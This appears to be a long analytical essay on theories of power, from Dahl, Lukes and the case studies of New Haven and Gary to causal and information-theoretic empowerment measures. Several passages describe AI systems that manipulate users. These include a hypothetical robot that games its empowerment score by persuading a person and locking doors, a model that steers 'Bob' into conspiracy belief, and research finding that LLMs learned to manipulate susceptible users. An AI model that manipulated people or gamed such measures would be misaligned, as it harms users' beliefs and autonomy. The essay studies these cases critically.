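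Dahl concluded that New Haven had changed from an oligarchy into a pluralist system. Before 1840, the same small elite had the wealth, education, social standing and public offices. By the 1950s the inequalities remained, but they were "dispersed", so a group that was strong in one resource was often weak in others. The mayor and his aides started most new programmes. Business leaders could often block proposals that threatened their interests but seldom took the initiative. Stone (2009), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, sees the absence of a hidden ruling elite as only the surface of Dahl's theory, which attributes the change to modernisation: as elections became more democratic and social roles more specialised, politics stopped depending on deference to patricians.

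In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff disputes Dahl's account. Dahl had listed 231 "social notables", from families who attended a debutante ball, and 238 "economic notables", and found only 24 names on both lists. Domhoff counts people as upper class if they belonged to at least one of three social clubs, and finds that 56% of 319 local directors and law partners did. He also cites archives showing that a Yale trustee lobbied the federal government for redevelopment money, and an interview in which a redevelopment official told Dahl's assistant that nothing happened without the approval of the city's largest bank.

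The club figures concern the bases of power, so they don't show that anyone changed a decision. The lobbying is more relevant, but M also depends on what would have happened without it. If the city would have received the money anyway, the trustee's M was close to 0. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a different objection, that studying decisions misses the issues that never reach a decision.

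### Power as a kind of cause

The chameleon's vote is correlated with the Senate's decision but does not cause it. Dahl noticed that his definition was close to a claim about causes, but he deliberately avoided equating the two because he thought philosophers had no generally accepted account of causation.

Others equated power with causation. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that "A has power over B" could be replaced by "A's behaviour causes B's behaviour". Correlation is symmetric but power usually is not, so Simon needed an account of causation with a direction. He used systems of equations, in which one variable is causally prior to another if the equations fix its value without reference to the other. Jack Nagel's *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975) treated A's preferences, rather than A's behaviour, as the cause. It defined power as an actual or potential causal relation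 between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. On this view, A can have power without giving an order, if A's preferences affect the outcome.

Structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, now make such claims precise. As Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, set them out, a model of this kind contains variables and a function for each variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and a random input. An intervention, written do(X = x), deletes the function for X and sets X to the value x, leaving every other function as it was. This cuts X off from its usual causes, so any change that follows must be an effect of X. Dahl's measure becomes

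M = P(x | do(w)) − P(x | do(not w)).

Suppose that a majority of senators favours 60% of bills, and that the majority is always large enough for one vote not to matter. The chameleon's situation then has three equations:

majority = "for" with probability 0.6, otherwise "against"

chameleon's vote = majority

result = majority

Among the recorded votes, a bill passes with probability 1 when the chameleon votes for it and 0 when he votes against it, so the old measure gives 1. An intervention replaces the second equation with a fixed vote. The result still depends only on the majority, so the bill passes with probability 0.6 however the chameleon votes, and M is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The satellite's M is also 0, because forcing Hoey to vote differently would not change George's vote.

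Dahl had something like an intervention in mind. In the student example, he assumed that nothing else relevant in Jones's environment had changed, which an intervention guarantees. But he used the notation of ordinary conditional probability, and the roll calls supplied only conditional probabilities. An intervention also gives an answer when A never varies. The trained assistant always sends B to the red room, so there are no observations of what happens when it does otherwise, and p₂ is undefined as a conditional probability. The model still determines where B would go if the lever moved the other way.

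This corrects the definition but does not supply the missing data. Suppose the chameleon misjudges the majority's view on one bill in ten, and majorities favour half of all bills. The roll calls alone would give M* = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A researcher who also knew the majority's view before each vote could separate the bills with majority support from those without it, find that the chameleon's vote made no difference in either group, and get 0. Even this comparison is impossible for a chameleon who never misjudges the majority, because he never votes against it.

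Measures in bits have the same weakness when researchers calculate them from observations. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) gives an example in which hot weather makes people both wear shorts and buy ice cream. The number of people in shorts carries 0.56 bits of information about a shop's sales, and advertising carries 0.41. If the shop sets each one itself, the shorts provide 0 bits of control over sales and the advertising still provides 0.41. The empowerment calculations for the four-door hall avoid this error because they start from a model that specifies what each action would do. An AI system that learned the probable effects of actions by watching people might make the error.

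In *Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks*, Kayaalp and Sayed (2023) introduce CausalRank, an algorithm that ranks agents in a network by overall influence, as Dahl and his colleagues tried to do with senators. They define an agent's influence as the change in the network's behaviour when someone intervenes on that agent. Two people may hold similar opinions because one persuaded the other or because they watch the same television channel, but only persuasion should count as influence. Kayaalp and Sayed can estimate influence without experiments because they assume a particular model of how people combine their own evidence with their neighbours' opinions, so the accuracy of the ranking depends on the accuracy of that model.

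### Obedience in advance

Jones may know his professor well enough to read the book before anyone threatens him. His chance of reading it is then 0.99 with or without a threat, so M, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0. Intervening on the threat would not reveal the professor's power either, because Jones has already finished the book when the threat arrives. Political scientists call such cases anticipated reactions, a term that goes back to Carl Friedrich in the 1930s.

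Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that Dahl's conditions exclude influence through anticipated reactions, because they require A to take some positive action and to have a demonstrable connection with B. He noted that this was relevant to Dahl's *Who Governs?*, in which politicians try to satisfy ordinary citizens when they expect to gain votes by it. Dahl's own definition therefore excludes much of the influence that citizens have in his account of New Haven.

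In such a case, A's power comes from the rule A would follow, not from anything A does. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) can represent this with causal games, in which several agents choose their own actions. A "mechanised" version adds a variable for each agent's decision rule and arrows showing which rules depend on which others. If Jones chooses his rule in light of the professor's, an arrow runs from the professor's rule to Jones's, even though Jones acts first.

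The modeller can then intervene on the rule. Under the rule "fail anyone who has not read the book", Jones reads it with probability 0.99. If the professor switches to "fail nobody over this book" and Jones learns of this before deciding, the probability falls to 0.01. M is again 0.98, although the professor never threatens or fails anyone. If Jones doesn't learn of the change, the probability stays at 0.99 and M is 0. Researchers call an intervention "pre-policy" if agents can adapt their rules to it and "post-policy" if they cannot. Anticipated reactions can be detected only with a pre-policy intervention.

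The change might also be visible to only some people, as when Jones has heard about the new rule but his classmate has not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) identifies a limitation of earlier work, which required an intervention to be visible to every agent or to none. The paper also uses causal games to represent commitment, in which an agent gains an advantage by fixing its policy before the game begins. A professor who would find it too much trouble to fail Jones has an incentive to commit in advance, since otherwise Jones has little reason to take the rule seriously.

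This requires more assumptions than Dahl's formula did. The modeller has to state how agents choose their rules, for example by each making the best response to the others. Several combinations of rules may satisfy that condition, so M may have a range of values. Hammond and colleagues also assume that everyone knows the basic facts of the game. But Jones may be responding to a reputation that his professor does not deserve, in which case a change in the professor's actual rule would not affect him.

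### Dahl's measure in bits

To compare M with information-theoretic empowerment, take the channel capacity from A's choice between doing w and not doing it to B's response.

| Example | p₁ | p₂ | M | Capacity from A's act to B's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite request to Jones | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 bits |
| President's television appeal | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.09 bits |
| Threat to fail Jones | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.92 bits |
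| Asking the son to mow the lawn | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 bit |

Both measures are 0 exactly when B's response is independent of A's act. But capacity doesn't show the direction of influence, so it is 1 bit both for a son who always obeys and for one who always does the opposite. Average optimal value doesn't show it either. If A cares only about which of two responses B gives, and the rewards for the two responses are independent and uniform, A's score is 1/2 + |M|/6, where |M| is the absolute value of M. This is 2/3 for both sons.

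Whether this is a defect depends on what A knows. A father who has noticed the pattern can keep his son at home by saying nothing, so he has as much power-to as the father of an obedient boy. If he hasn't noticed, he will keep unintentionally causing his son to go swimming, and the negative sign describes his position better than the full bit.

The two measures can also differ for cases with the same direction. An appeal that raises the chance of a tax increase from 0 to 0.3 has the same M as the one in the table but roughly twice the capacity, about 0.18 bits. Its capacity is higher because, if the Senate never raises taxes without an appeal, a tax increase proves that the president made one.

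Capacity has an advantage over M when A has more than two options, because a single figure covers them all. Suppose A calls out the colour of one of four doors, and B is as unreliable as the doors in the faulty hall, taking the named door with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The capacity is again about 0.64 bits. M covers one response at a time, and its value depends on what "not w" means. For the red door, calling out "red" has an M of 0.45 if the alternative is silence, which leaves B to choose at random, and 0.6 if the alternative is calling out "blue".

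Bits provide a common scale, which Dahl thought impossible, but only by treating every yes-or-no response as equally important. Dahl wanted researchers to decide for themselves how important each response is. If he fully controls whether his son bathes and whether the boy brushes his teeth, he has 2 bits to his neighbour's 1. If he could decide separately how each of 49 undergraduates would vote, he would have 49 bits, and so would someone who could do the same with 49 senators.

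Gatlen Culp has tried to extend Dahl's measure to situations with several agents and more than two possible acts. The work is unfinished, and he warns that parts of it may be wrong. He proposes measures of the power an agent adds to a group, of one agent's power against another's, and of the power of coalitions. He also lists three limits of Dahl's approach. One, which Dahl himself pointed out, is that there is no principled way to compare scopes in different domains. Another is that the modeller has to decide which acts are available and who counts as a controller. The meaning of "not w" is a small instance of that problem.

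Dahl's measure also loses information when it represents chains of influence. Suppose that A can affect B only through a third person, C, and that each of them either acts or does not. A's M over B is then the product of A's M over C and C's M over B. The result is 0.25 if both links are 0.5, but also if A's M over C is 0.25 and C's M over B is 1. The measure does not distinguish the first case from the second, in which C has complete control over B and A has little control over C.

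## Control over what comes up for decision

Dahl's study of New Haven covered issues that had already come up for decision. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that people also use power to keep issues from coming up. Building on this dispute, the social theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974, expanded in 2005). In the first, A prevails over B when they openly disagree about a decision. In the second, A controls which issues come up for decision. In the third, A shapes what B wants, so that B has no complaint to raise.

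### The second face of power

Bachrach and Baratz noticed that sociologists who studied American towns kept finding that a few people held most of the power, while political scientists kept finding that many people shared it. They concluded that each group's method had determined what it found. The political scientists recorded who proposed and vetoed measures, which shows only one "face" of power. The other appears when a person or group, A, sustains values and procedures that limit public debate to issues harmless to A. When A is most successful, researchers have no decision on a specific issue to observe.

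In New Haven, a citizens' commission never vetoed the mayor's redevelopment proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had little power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, answered that the lack of vetoes was only one piece of Dahl's evidence, and that New Haven's residents had come to see the commission as a tool of the mayor. That evidence may settle the case, but the record of proposals and vetoes alone cannot, because it fits both accounts.

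In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) gave the name "nondecision-making" to what happens when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations or force prevent a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. It differs from deciding to do nothing, because nobody has to decide anything. They cite a small town known in the research literature as Springdale, where school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet, knowing that rural values prevailed, that the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders came from the professions.

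Their 1970 book, *Power and Poverty*, moved closer to Dahl by treating a nondecision as a decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. According to the book, opponents may stifle a demand before anyone voices it, keep it hidden, block it before it reaches decision-makers, or wreck it when officials carry out the policy. Lukes thinks this emphasis on decisions was a mistake, since institutions can keep an issue off the agenda without anyone choosing that result.

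### Dirty air in two steel cities

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson tried to study such a case by asking why some American cities took up air pollution as a political issue much later than others. According to Lukes, Crenson first showed that neither pollution levels nor the social make-up of the population could fully explain the differences. He then compared East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

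Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on one company, US Steel, which had built the city. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it acted on pollution. Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation for power kept the issue from arising in Gary for years, because people anticipated how the company would react. The company itself did very little. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way, so there was never a fight. Even when the threat of state or federal action helped force the issue, US Steel influenced the content of the new rules without taking any action on them. A researcher who counted successful proposals and vetoes would have given the company a score of zero.

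Comparing Gary with East Chicago cannot separate the effect of a dominant company from that of a strong party, because Gary had both and East Chicago had neither. Crenson therefore analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended to be less likely to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept silent about it. A strong party organisation generally made it less likely too, since clean air offers few of the specific favours that party machines trade in. But where industry had a strong reputation for power, a strong party made it more likely that pollution would become an issue.

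Crenson also found that issues compete for attention. Where business development was a prominent local topic, people tended to ignore dirty air, so campaigners could push one issue off the agenda just by promoting another. This counted against the pluralist assumption that issues gain and lose prominence independently. All of these results are correlations, and cities with powerful industries may have differed from the rest in ways that were not captured in the interviews.

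### Studying what did not happen

The political scientist Nelson Polsby had already objected in 1963 that for every event there are infinitely many alternatives that did not occur. An ordinary study of decisions had a reasonable chance of detecting an alternative that residents wanted and pursued, but if only the researcher thought it important, the researcher's opinions would determine the findings. Wolfinger added that if a theory predicts that tenants will demand better housing and they don't, researchers can't tell from their silence whether somebody's power stopped them or the theory is wrong.

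He also thought the concept had become too broad to be useful. Under the 1970 definition, a decision-maker seemed to make a nondecision every time he won. In their study of Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz even counted a business association's warm support for racial integration as a nondecision, because it helped keep middle-class and militant black residents divided. If support for a cause can count as suppressing it, it is hard to say what evidence would show that there was no suppression.

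Bachrach and Baratz replied that although a nondecision is invisible, a researcher can observe the grievance and the values and rules that keep it from coming up for decision. This approach works for Springdale's school administrators, who could describe their grievances to an interviewer. It doesn't help when nobody expresses a grievance, and in 1970 Bachrach and Baratz accepted that researchers must then presume a consensus.

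Lukes replies more generally that any claim that A exercised power over B, including Dahl's claims, depends on what B would otherwise have done. In an open conflict, if B wanted one thing and A got another, B would presumably have done what B wanted. Without open conflict, the researcher needs other evidence, which the comparison with East Chicago provides for Gary. Frederick Frey's *Comment* (1971) on Wolfinger's article likewise divides the research into two stages, in which the researcher first uses theory and comparison to establish which attempts at influence to expect, and then looks for whatever prevented them.

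For air pollution, this largely answers both critics. The event missing in Gary occurred in a similar city next door, so the researcher did not invent it. The theory that people will demand cleaner air also passed a test there. However, the method depends on how closely the cases match, and it cannot help with an issue that every city has suppressed. Wolfinger was not persuaded that the concept was needed, but in his *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* he credited Frey with rescuing it from its ideological setting.

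Lukes assumes that the people of Gary would have preferred clean air provided that they did not lose jobs over it. David Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that whether they would have lost jobs is the central question. Residents who depend on one employer have more to fear from offending it than residents who can choose among several, so East Chicago does not show what Gary would have chosen given the greater risk to its residents' jobs. This weakens the claim that silence was against the residents' interests, but not the claim that US Steel affected the agenda, because fear of losing jobs would be one of the ways it did so.

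Baldwin also argues that Dahl's 1957 concept of power already covers control of the agenda. On his reading, the critics were attacking one of six practical measures of influence in *Who Governs?* rather than the concept itself. Lukes has conceded that the abstract concept is broad enough, but he maintains that a narrower one guided Dahl's research in New Haven.

### Locking doors before the choice

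Suppose that A locks two of the four doors before B chooses. A researcher who watches only the choice sees B walk freely through one of two open doors. The formal measures reflect what A did, provided that the modeller compares the hall before and after the doors are locked. B's scores on all three basic measures drop to those of the hall with two working doors; information-theoretic empowerment, for example, falls from 2 bits to 1. Oberman counts one situation as at least as powerful as another if it offers every future that the other offers, and no measure that respects this ordering can rise when A only removes futures.

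These measures also record losses that B does not mind. If B wanted the red room and the red door is still open, B has lost 1 bit but has no grievance, so Bachrach and Baratz would presume a consensus.

The modeller can also calculate A's power over the agenda. Suppose A must choose two of four doors to leave open, each leading to a different room, and B then enters whichever available room B prefers. B will never enter the least attractive room, but A can steer B into any of the other three by opening its door and the door to a room B likes less. A's information-theoretic empowerment with respect to B's location is therefore log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Yet B always gets the preferred room of the two available, so someone who studied only that final choice would conclude that B had all the power.

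Gary is harder to represent because nobody locked anything. A city that can choose between dirty and clean air, and will keep its jobs either way, has two possible futures, which give it 1 bit. If its main employer would leave in response to regulation, the futures are dirty air with jobs and clean air without them, which still give it 1 bit. Average optimal value also stays at 2/3 if the modeller gives every future an independent uniform reward. The employer has replaced one future with another that most residents would like less, but the scores change only if the modeller assumes that people value their jobs. Oberman's ordering doesn't rank the two situations, since each contains a future that the other lacks.

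### The door that nobody listed

Suppose the hall once had a fifth door, leading to a fifth room, and A bricked it up and hid it behind panelling. A modeller who knows about the door would calculate that B's information-theoretic empowerment fell from log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits, to 2 bits, but one who lists only four doors would calculate 2 bits both before and after. Other measures calculated from that list would not change either, nor would Oberman's ordering, which compares futures built from fixed sets of states and actions.

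B's measured loss also depends on the baseline. If the modeller lists all the doors but uses a baseline in which A has already locked two, B starts with 1 bit and appears to lose nothing.

Somebody has to choose the list and the baseline, and this choice can be a form of agenda control in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, because it settles which of B's losses can count before anybody discusses them. Suppose a company trains a robot to preserve B's information-theoretic empowerment, using a model with four doors. The robot would have a reason to keep those four doors clear, but it could stack boxes in front of an unlisted fifth door without lowering its score, even if B objected.

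The choice of states and actions gives the modeller power over B only when people use the scores to train a system, approve it or decide whether B has a complaint. The modeller need not intend this effect, since Lukes holds that people can exercise power without knowing the consequences of what they do, as long as they could have found out. On his view, a drug company that failed to discover its product's dangers exercised power over its customers, but cigarette companies did not do so before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By that standard, a modeller who left out a door exercised power only if they could have discovered the omission, for example by asking B.

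A richer model can fix any particular omission. Once the modeller adds the fifth door, closing it lowers B's score just as closing any other door would. The modeller can also add A's option of hiding doors, and can look for omissions as Crenson did, by finding a similar hall and asking why it has five doors when this one has four.

But extra detail can also hide a loss. If the red room counts as a hundred separate floor tiles, B has 103 possible final states. When A locks two of the other doors, 101 remain, and B's information-theoretic empowerment falls by only about 0.03 bits. If A locks the red door and one other, it falls by about 5.7 bits. In the original model, either act reduces it by exactly 1 bit. Oberman's ordering avoids this distortion because locking two doors shrinks the set of futures at any level of detail. However, the ordering shows only that B has lost something, not how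 much.

The modeller cannot solve the problem by listing every option, since Polsby's point about infinitely many alternatives applies to models as much as to city politics. But a modeller who includes only the options that people currently discuss or use would reproduce the bias of the political system being studied, as Lukes accuses the pluralists of doing. In Gary, a model built this way before the issue emerged could have left out pollution controls altogether.

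## Shaping what people want and believe

If B does not mind that A has locked a door, A may have already changed what B wants. This is Lukes's third dimension of power. He calls getting other people to have the desires you want them to have "the supreme exercise of power". He thinks control of information, the mass media and ordinary upbringing can all do this, even without a science fiction dictatorship. He finds examples in Dahl's own book on New Haven, where the public of the early nineteenth century shared the elite's belief in its right to govern.

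### The argument from real interests

The 1974 argument has four steps:

1. A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that is contrary to B's interests.
2. B's interests may differ from what B wants or complains about.
3. A can shape B's perceptions and wants so that B accepts the existing order, because B can imagine no alternative, thinks it natural or believes that God ordained it.
4. A can therefore exercise power over B when B has no grievance and nobody can observe a conflict.

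Lukes objects that Bachrach and Baratz rule out manipulated consensus by definition when they presume a consensus wherever nobody has a grievance. Where consensus is manipulated, he sees a "latent conflict" between the interests of the powerful and the real interests of everyone else. People's real interests are roughly what they would choose if they could judge independently of the power others have over them.

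In 2005 Lukes withdrew his earlier definition of power. He now held that power is a capacity its holder may never use, and that a powerful person can also advance other people's interests. His earlier definition had covered only domination, which is one kind of power. He had also treated each person as having a single set of interests, when everyone has several that conflict. His narrower claim still depends on real interests, because the third dimension of power works against people by misleading them about what is good for them.

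Polsby had already attacked the idea that analysts can assign "real" interests to a social class in 1963. He argued that they could then dismiss any disagreement from its members as "false consciousness", and nothing the members did could prove them wrong. False consciousness is a Marxist term for mistaken beliefs that lead people to support a system that harms them. Lukes answers that claims about real interests are testable, because researchers can watch what people do when the power over them weakens. His examples include Indian untouchables, many of whom converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism to escape the caste system.

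In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James Scott, a critic of Lukes, argued that slaves, serfs, untouchables and prisoners consent only in public. Among themselves, and in their religious life, they express dissent and look for ways to thwart their masters. Lukes's example also fits this argument, because if untouchables left the caste system as soon as they could, perhaps they had never accepted it. Lukes grants that hidden resistance is common but thinks it highly unlikely to be the full explanation. He cites a list by the sociologist Charles Tilly of reasons why subordinate people do not rebel more often. They may be unaware of their true interests, get something in return, lack the means to resist or fear force. Lukes agrees with Tilly that all of these explanations can hold at once. A researcher therefore has to rule out the other explanations before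 inferring from people's silence that the third dimension of power is at work.

Lukes denies that the idea is inherently paternalist, as critics have charged. That seems right, since finding that A has misled B does not entitle anyone to make B's decisions. He also stopped looking for one definitive account of a person's real interests, and now holds that the account depends on what the researcher is trying to explain. This makes the concept less presumptuous, but two careful researchers could then disagree about whether the same relationship involves power.

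### Quiet in an Appalachian valley

John Gaventa, who had studied with Lukes at Oxford, tried to test all three dimensions in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980). He studied a coal-mining valley near the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, where a British company owned most of the land. The residents were poor and had obvious reasons to complain, but seldom did. Gaventa followed the valley's history from the company's arrival in the late nineteenth century to the 1970s and compared its quiet periods with its rebellions.

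He found that the dimensions reinforced one another. The company and its allies could defeat open challenges because they controlled jobs and housing. After enough defeats, people stopped raising issues, and local institutions gave them few opportunities to do so. Because they stayed silent for so long, they lost the chance to work out their own view of their situation, and many came to see it as inevitable. When residents formed community organizations in the 1970s, they took up issues such as the company's low property taxes, which suggests that their earlier silence was not a sign of contentment.

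Gaventa's history of one valley serves the same purpose as Crenson's comparison of two cities, because it shows what people did when conditions changed. It is less conclusive about what they wanted, since someone who expects to lose, and could also lose their house, has good reason to keep quiet even if their views haven't changed. The clearest evidence for the third dimension of power would be resignation that continues after the threat is gone.

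### Wanting what is within reach

People can also lose a desire without anyone trying to remove it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster describes adaptive preference formation, an unconscious process in which people stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want something else. This is a problem for Lukes, because rulers may benefit from their subjects' resignation without having caused it, and Elster doubts that rulers could produce it at will.

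Lukes responds with John Stuart Mill's account of Victorian women, whose upbringing taught them to see their subjection as natural. He also holds that the powerful need not intend such effects. In many cases his view is compatible with the one he is answering, because A restricts what B can do and B's own psychology then changes what B wants or believes.

The economist Amartya Sen illustrates how far adaptation can go with a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, although there was little reason to think the widows were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Both conclude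 that satisfaction is a poor guide to how well people's lives are going. But adapting is often sensible, as when an injured footballer takes up coaching, so an adapted preference does not by itself show that anyone has exercised power.

### Persuasion in the hall

Suppose all four doors in the hall work and B wants to go to the library. A persuades B to want only the red room, then locks the other three doors.

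| Stage | Rooms B can reach | Information-theoretic empowerment | Average optimal value | B's chance of reaching the room B now wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A acts | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 | 100% |
| After the persuasion | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 | 100% |
| After A locks three doors | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 | 100% |

A measure based on B's current goal shows no loss at any stage. If a company trained a robot to keep that measure high, the robot could persuade B to want the red room and then lock every other door without lowering its score. Measures that cover many goals avoid this error, because they count the locked library as a loss even though B no longer wants to go there. But they do not change when A persuades B, because they do not depend on what B actually wants.

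The order of events also matters. If A locks the doors first, B's chance of reaching the room B wants falls from 100% to 0%. If B then comes to prefer the red room, as Elster's fox would, the chance returns to 100%, as if A had unlocked the library. The final situation is the same whether A persuaded B before locking the doors or B adapted afterwards, so no calculation from that situation alone can distinguish the two.

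Effective empowerment depends on what B actually does, so persuasion can change it. If B used to pick doors at random and now always picks the red one, B's effective empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0. It would fall by the same amount if B had settled on a favourite room without being persuaded. If B already went to the library every time, it was 0 before the persuasion and stays at 0.

Dahl's M does better because it measures A's influence on B. If B would certainly have gone to the library, M for B being in the red room is 1 − 0 = 1, the same as for the lever. However, M is also 1 whether A truthfully warned B of a fire in the library or made it up. Lukes is undecided about whether rational persuasion is a form of power. A causes B to think differently, which looks like power, but B freely accepts A's reasons, which suggests that the reasons, rather than A, changed B's mind.

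### The part that Oberman leaves out

Oberman connects the three dimensions to a decision model of a person who receives advice from an AI system. The person follows the advice in a share ε of cases and otherwise acts on a plan that does not depend on it. For each possible utility function (a numerical statement of what someone wants, like a reward function), there is a value the person can guarantee whatever the system says. The person's power is the set of these values. The system's power is the largest change it can make to the probability of any outcome, compared with the default course of events.

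If B goes to the library by default and follows advice 40% of the time, the system's power is 0.4, because it can direct B elsewhere in those cases. B can guarantee a 60% chance of reaching any room B might choose.

In Oberman's mapping, the default course corresponds to what B would "otherwise do" in Dahl's definition, and ε corresponds to the extent of A's power. Control of the agenda corresponds to reducing what the person can guarantee. The third dimension would be a change in the person's utility function, which Oberman leaves out of the model for future work. His definition of human power covers every utility function at once, so in the hall it behaves like the other many-goal measures. After A persuades B, B can still guarantee a 60% chance of reaching any given room.

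### Models in which wants can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model changing wants by adding a "cognitive state", which covers a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob rates this at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if the interaction lasts at least three steps. No course of action is best by both Bob's original wants and the believer's, because the first require never showing him such material and the second require always showing it.

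Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose wants should count, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. A rule that uses only the person's initial wants protects the original Bob. But if Bob starts as a believer, it gives the system a reason to keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Another rule permits only actions that every possible version of the person would prefer to inaction, and in Bob's case no action qualifies. They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome, so the mathematics does not determine whether Bob has fallen for propaganda or benefited from therapy.

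Some of the same researchers later trained language models on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). They found that even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models could learn to identify and manipulate those users while treating everyone else normally. The models' average behaviour could therefore look harmless.

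### Beliefs and judgements in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues looked for related patterns in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team counted people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs were inaccurate, their value judgements were not authentically their own, or their actions did not fit their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's authentic values, the team mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion.

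One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, the researchers looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. The table combines figures from the paper and a summary by Anthropic.

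| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

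Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development. In typical cases, users asked whether a partner was manipulative and accepted a confident verdict, or asked for a message and sent it unchanged.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users had apparently acted against their values, but above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Most users who had apparently adopted false beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret. This fits Lukes's claim that the absence of a grievance proves little, and it means a company can't rely on complaints to find such cases.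 The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why, though the mix of people who chose to leave ratings may have changed.

Anthropic stresses that users actively sought these answers and were not passive victims of manipulation. Lukes's view allows for that, since he set out to explain willing compliance. It is harder to tell whether anybody's wants changed. The study's category for value judgements records that people handed a judgement over, but someone can ask "am I wrong?" without adopting new values. The researchers warn that finding no actual distortion of values is not evidence that there was none. Someone whose values changed completely because of a conversation might not regret it.

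### What B would have wanted without A

Dahl's M can measure persuasion because it works for any response, including a want. Suppose that B would have been equally likely to prefer any of the four rooms without A's persuasion, but is certain to prefer the red one after it. Then M = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Carroll and colleagues use a more general version of this comparison. They define influence as any change in how a person's reward function develops over time, compared with how it would have developed if the AI system had done nothing.

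To calculate either quantity, the modeller must specify what would happen in A's absence. If an AI assistant declines to answer, the user may ask a friend, search the web or drop the question, and each could leave the user wanting different things. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. It may be impossible to define for influences that last a lifetime, because nobody can say what a woman in Mill's England would have wanted if no one had brought her up.

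The comparison also treats whatever B would have wanted without A as the neutral baseline. In Nussbaum's example, the women would still not have demanded clean water without the government programme. The programme would therefore score highly for influence, while the deprivation that had shaped their expectations would count as part of the baseline. Lukes's standard avoids this result because its baseline is what people would choose if they were free of domination from any source. But nobody has observed the women in that condition, so a researcher has to decide which influences would leave their judgement free.

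Part of the difficulty would disappear if the researcher told B what A had done and then asked again. If B wanted the red room only because A had lied about a fire in the library, B should stop wanting it after learning the truth. This test would reveal much less about wants B had acquired over a whole upbringing, because B would be using the results of that upbringing to judge it.

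## Domination: power that is held but not used

In most of the cases so far, A does something to B, such as bolting a door, issuing a threat or telling a lie. Suppose instead that A has a key that can lock any three of the hall's four doors, but A is fond of B and never uses it. B goes wherever B likes. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that B is still unfree, because A dominates B. In his sense, A dominates B when A has the power to interfere in B's choices and B does not control that power, whether or not A uses it. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) recounts one of Pettit's own illustrations, in which a doorkeeper can shut a set of open doors at will.

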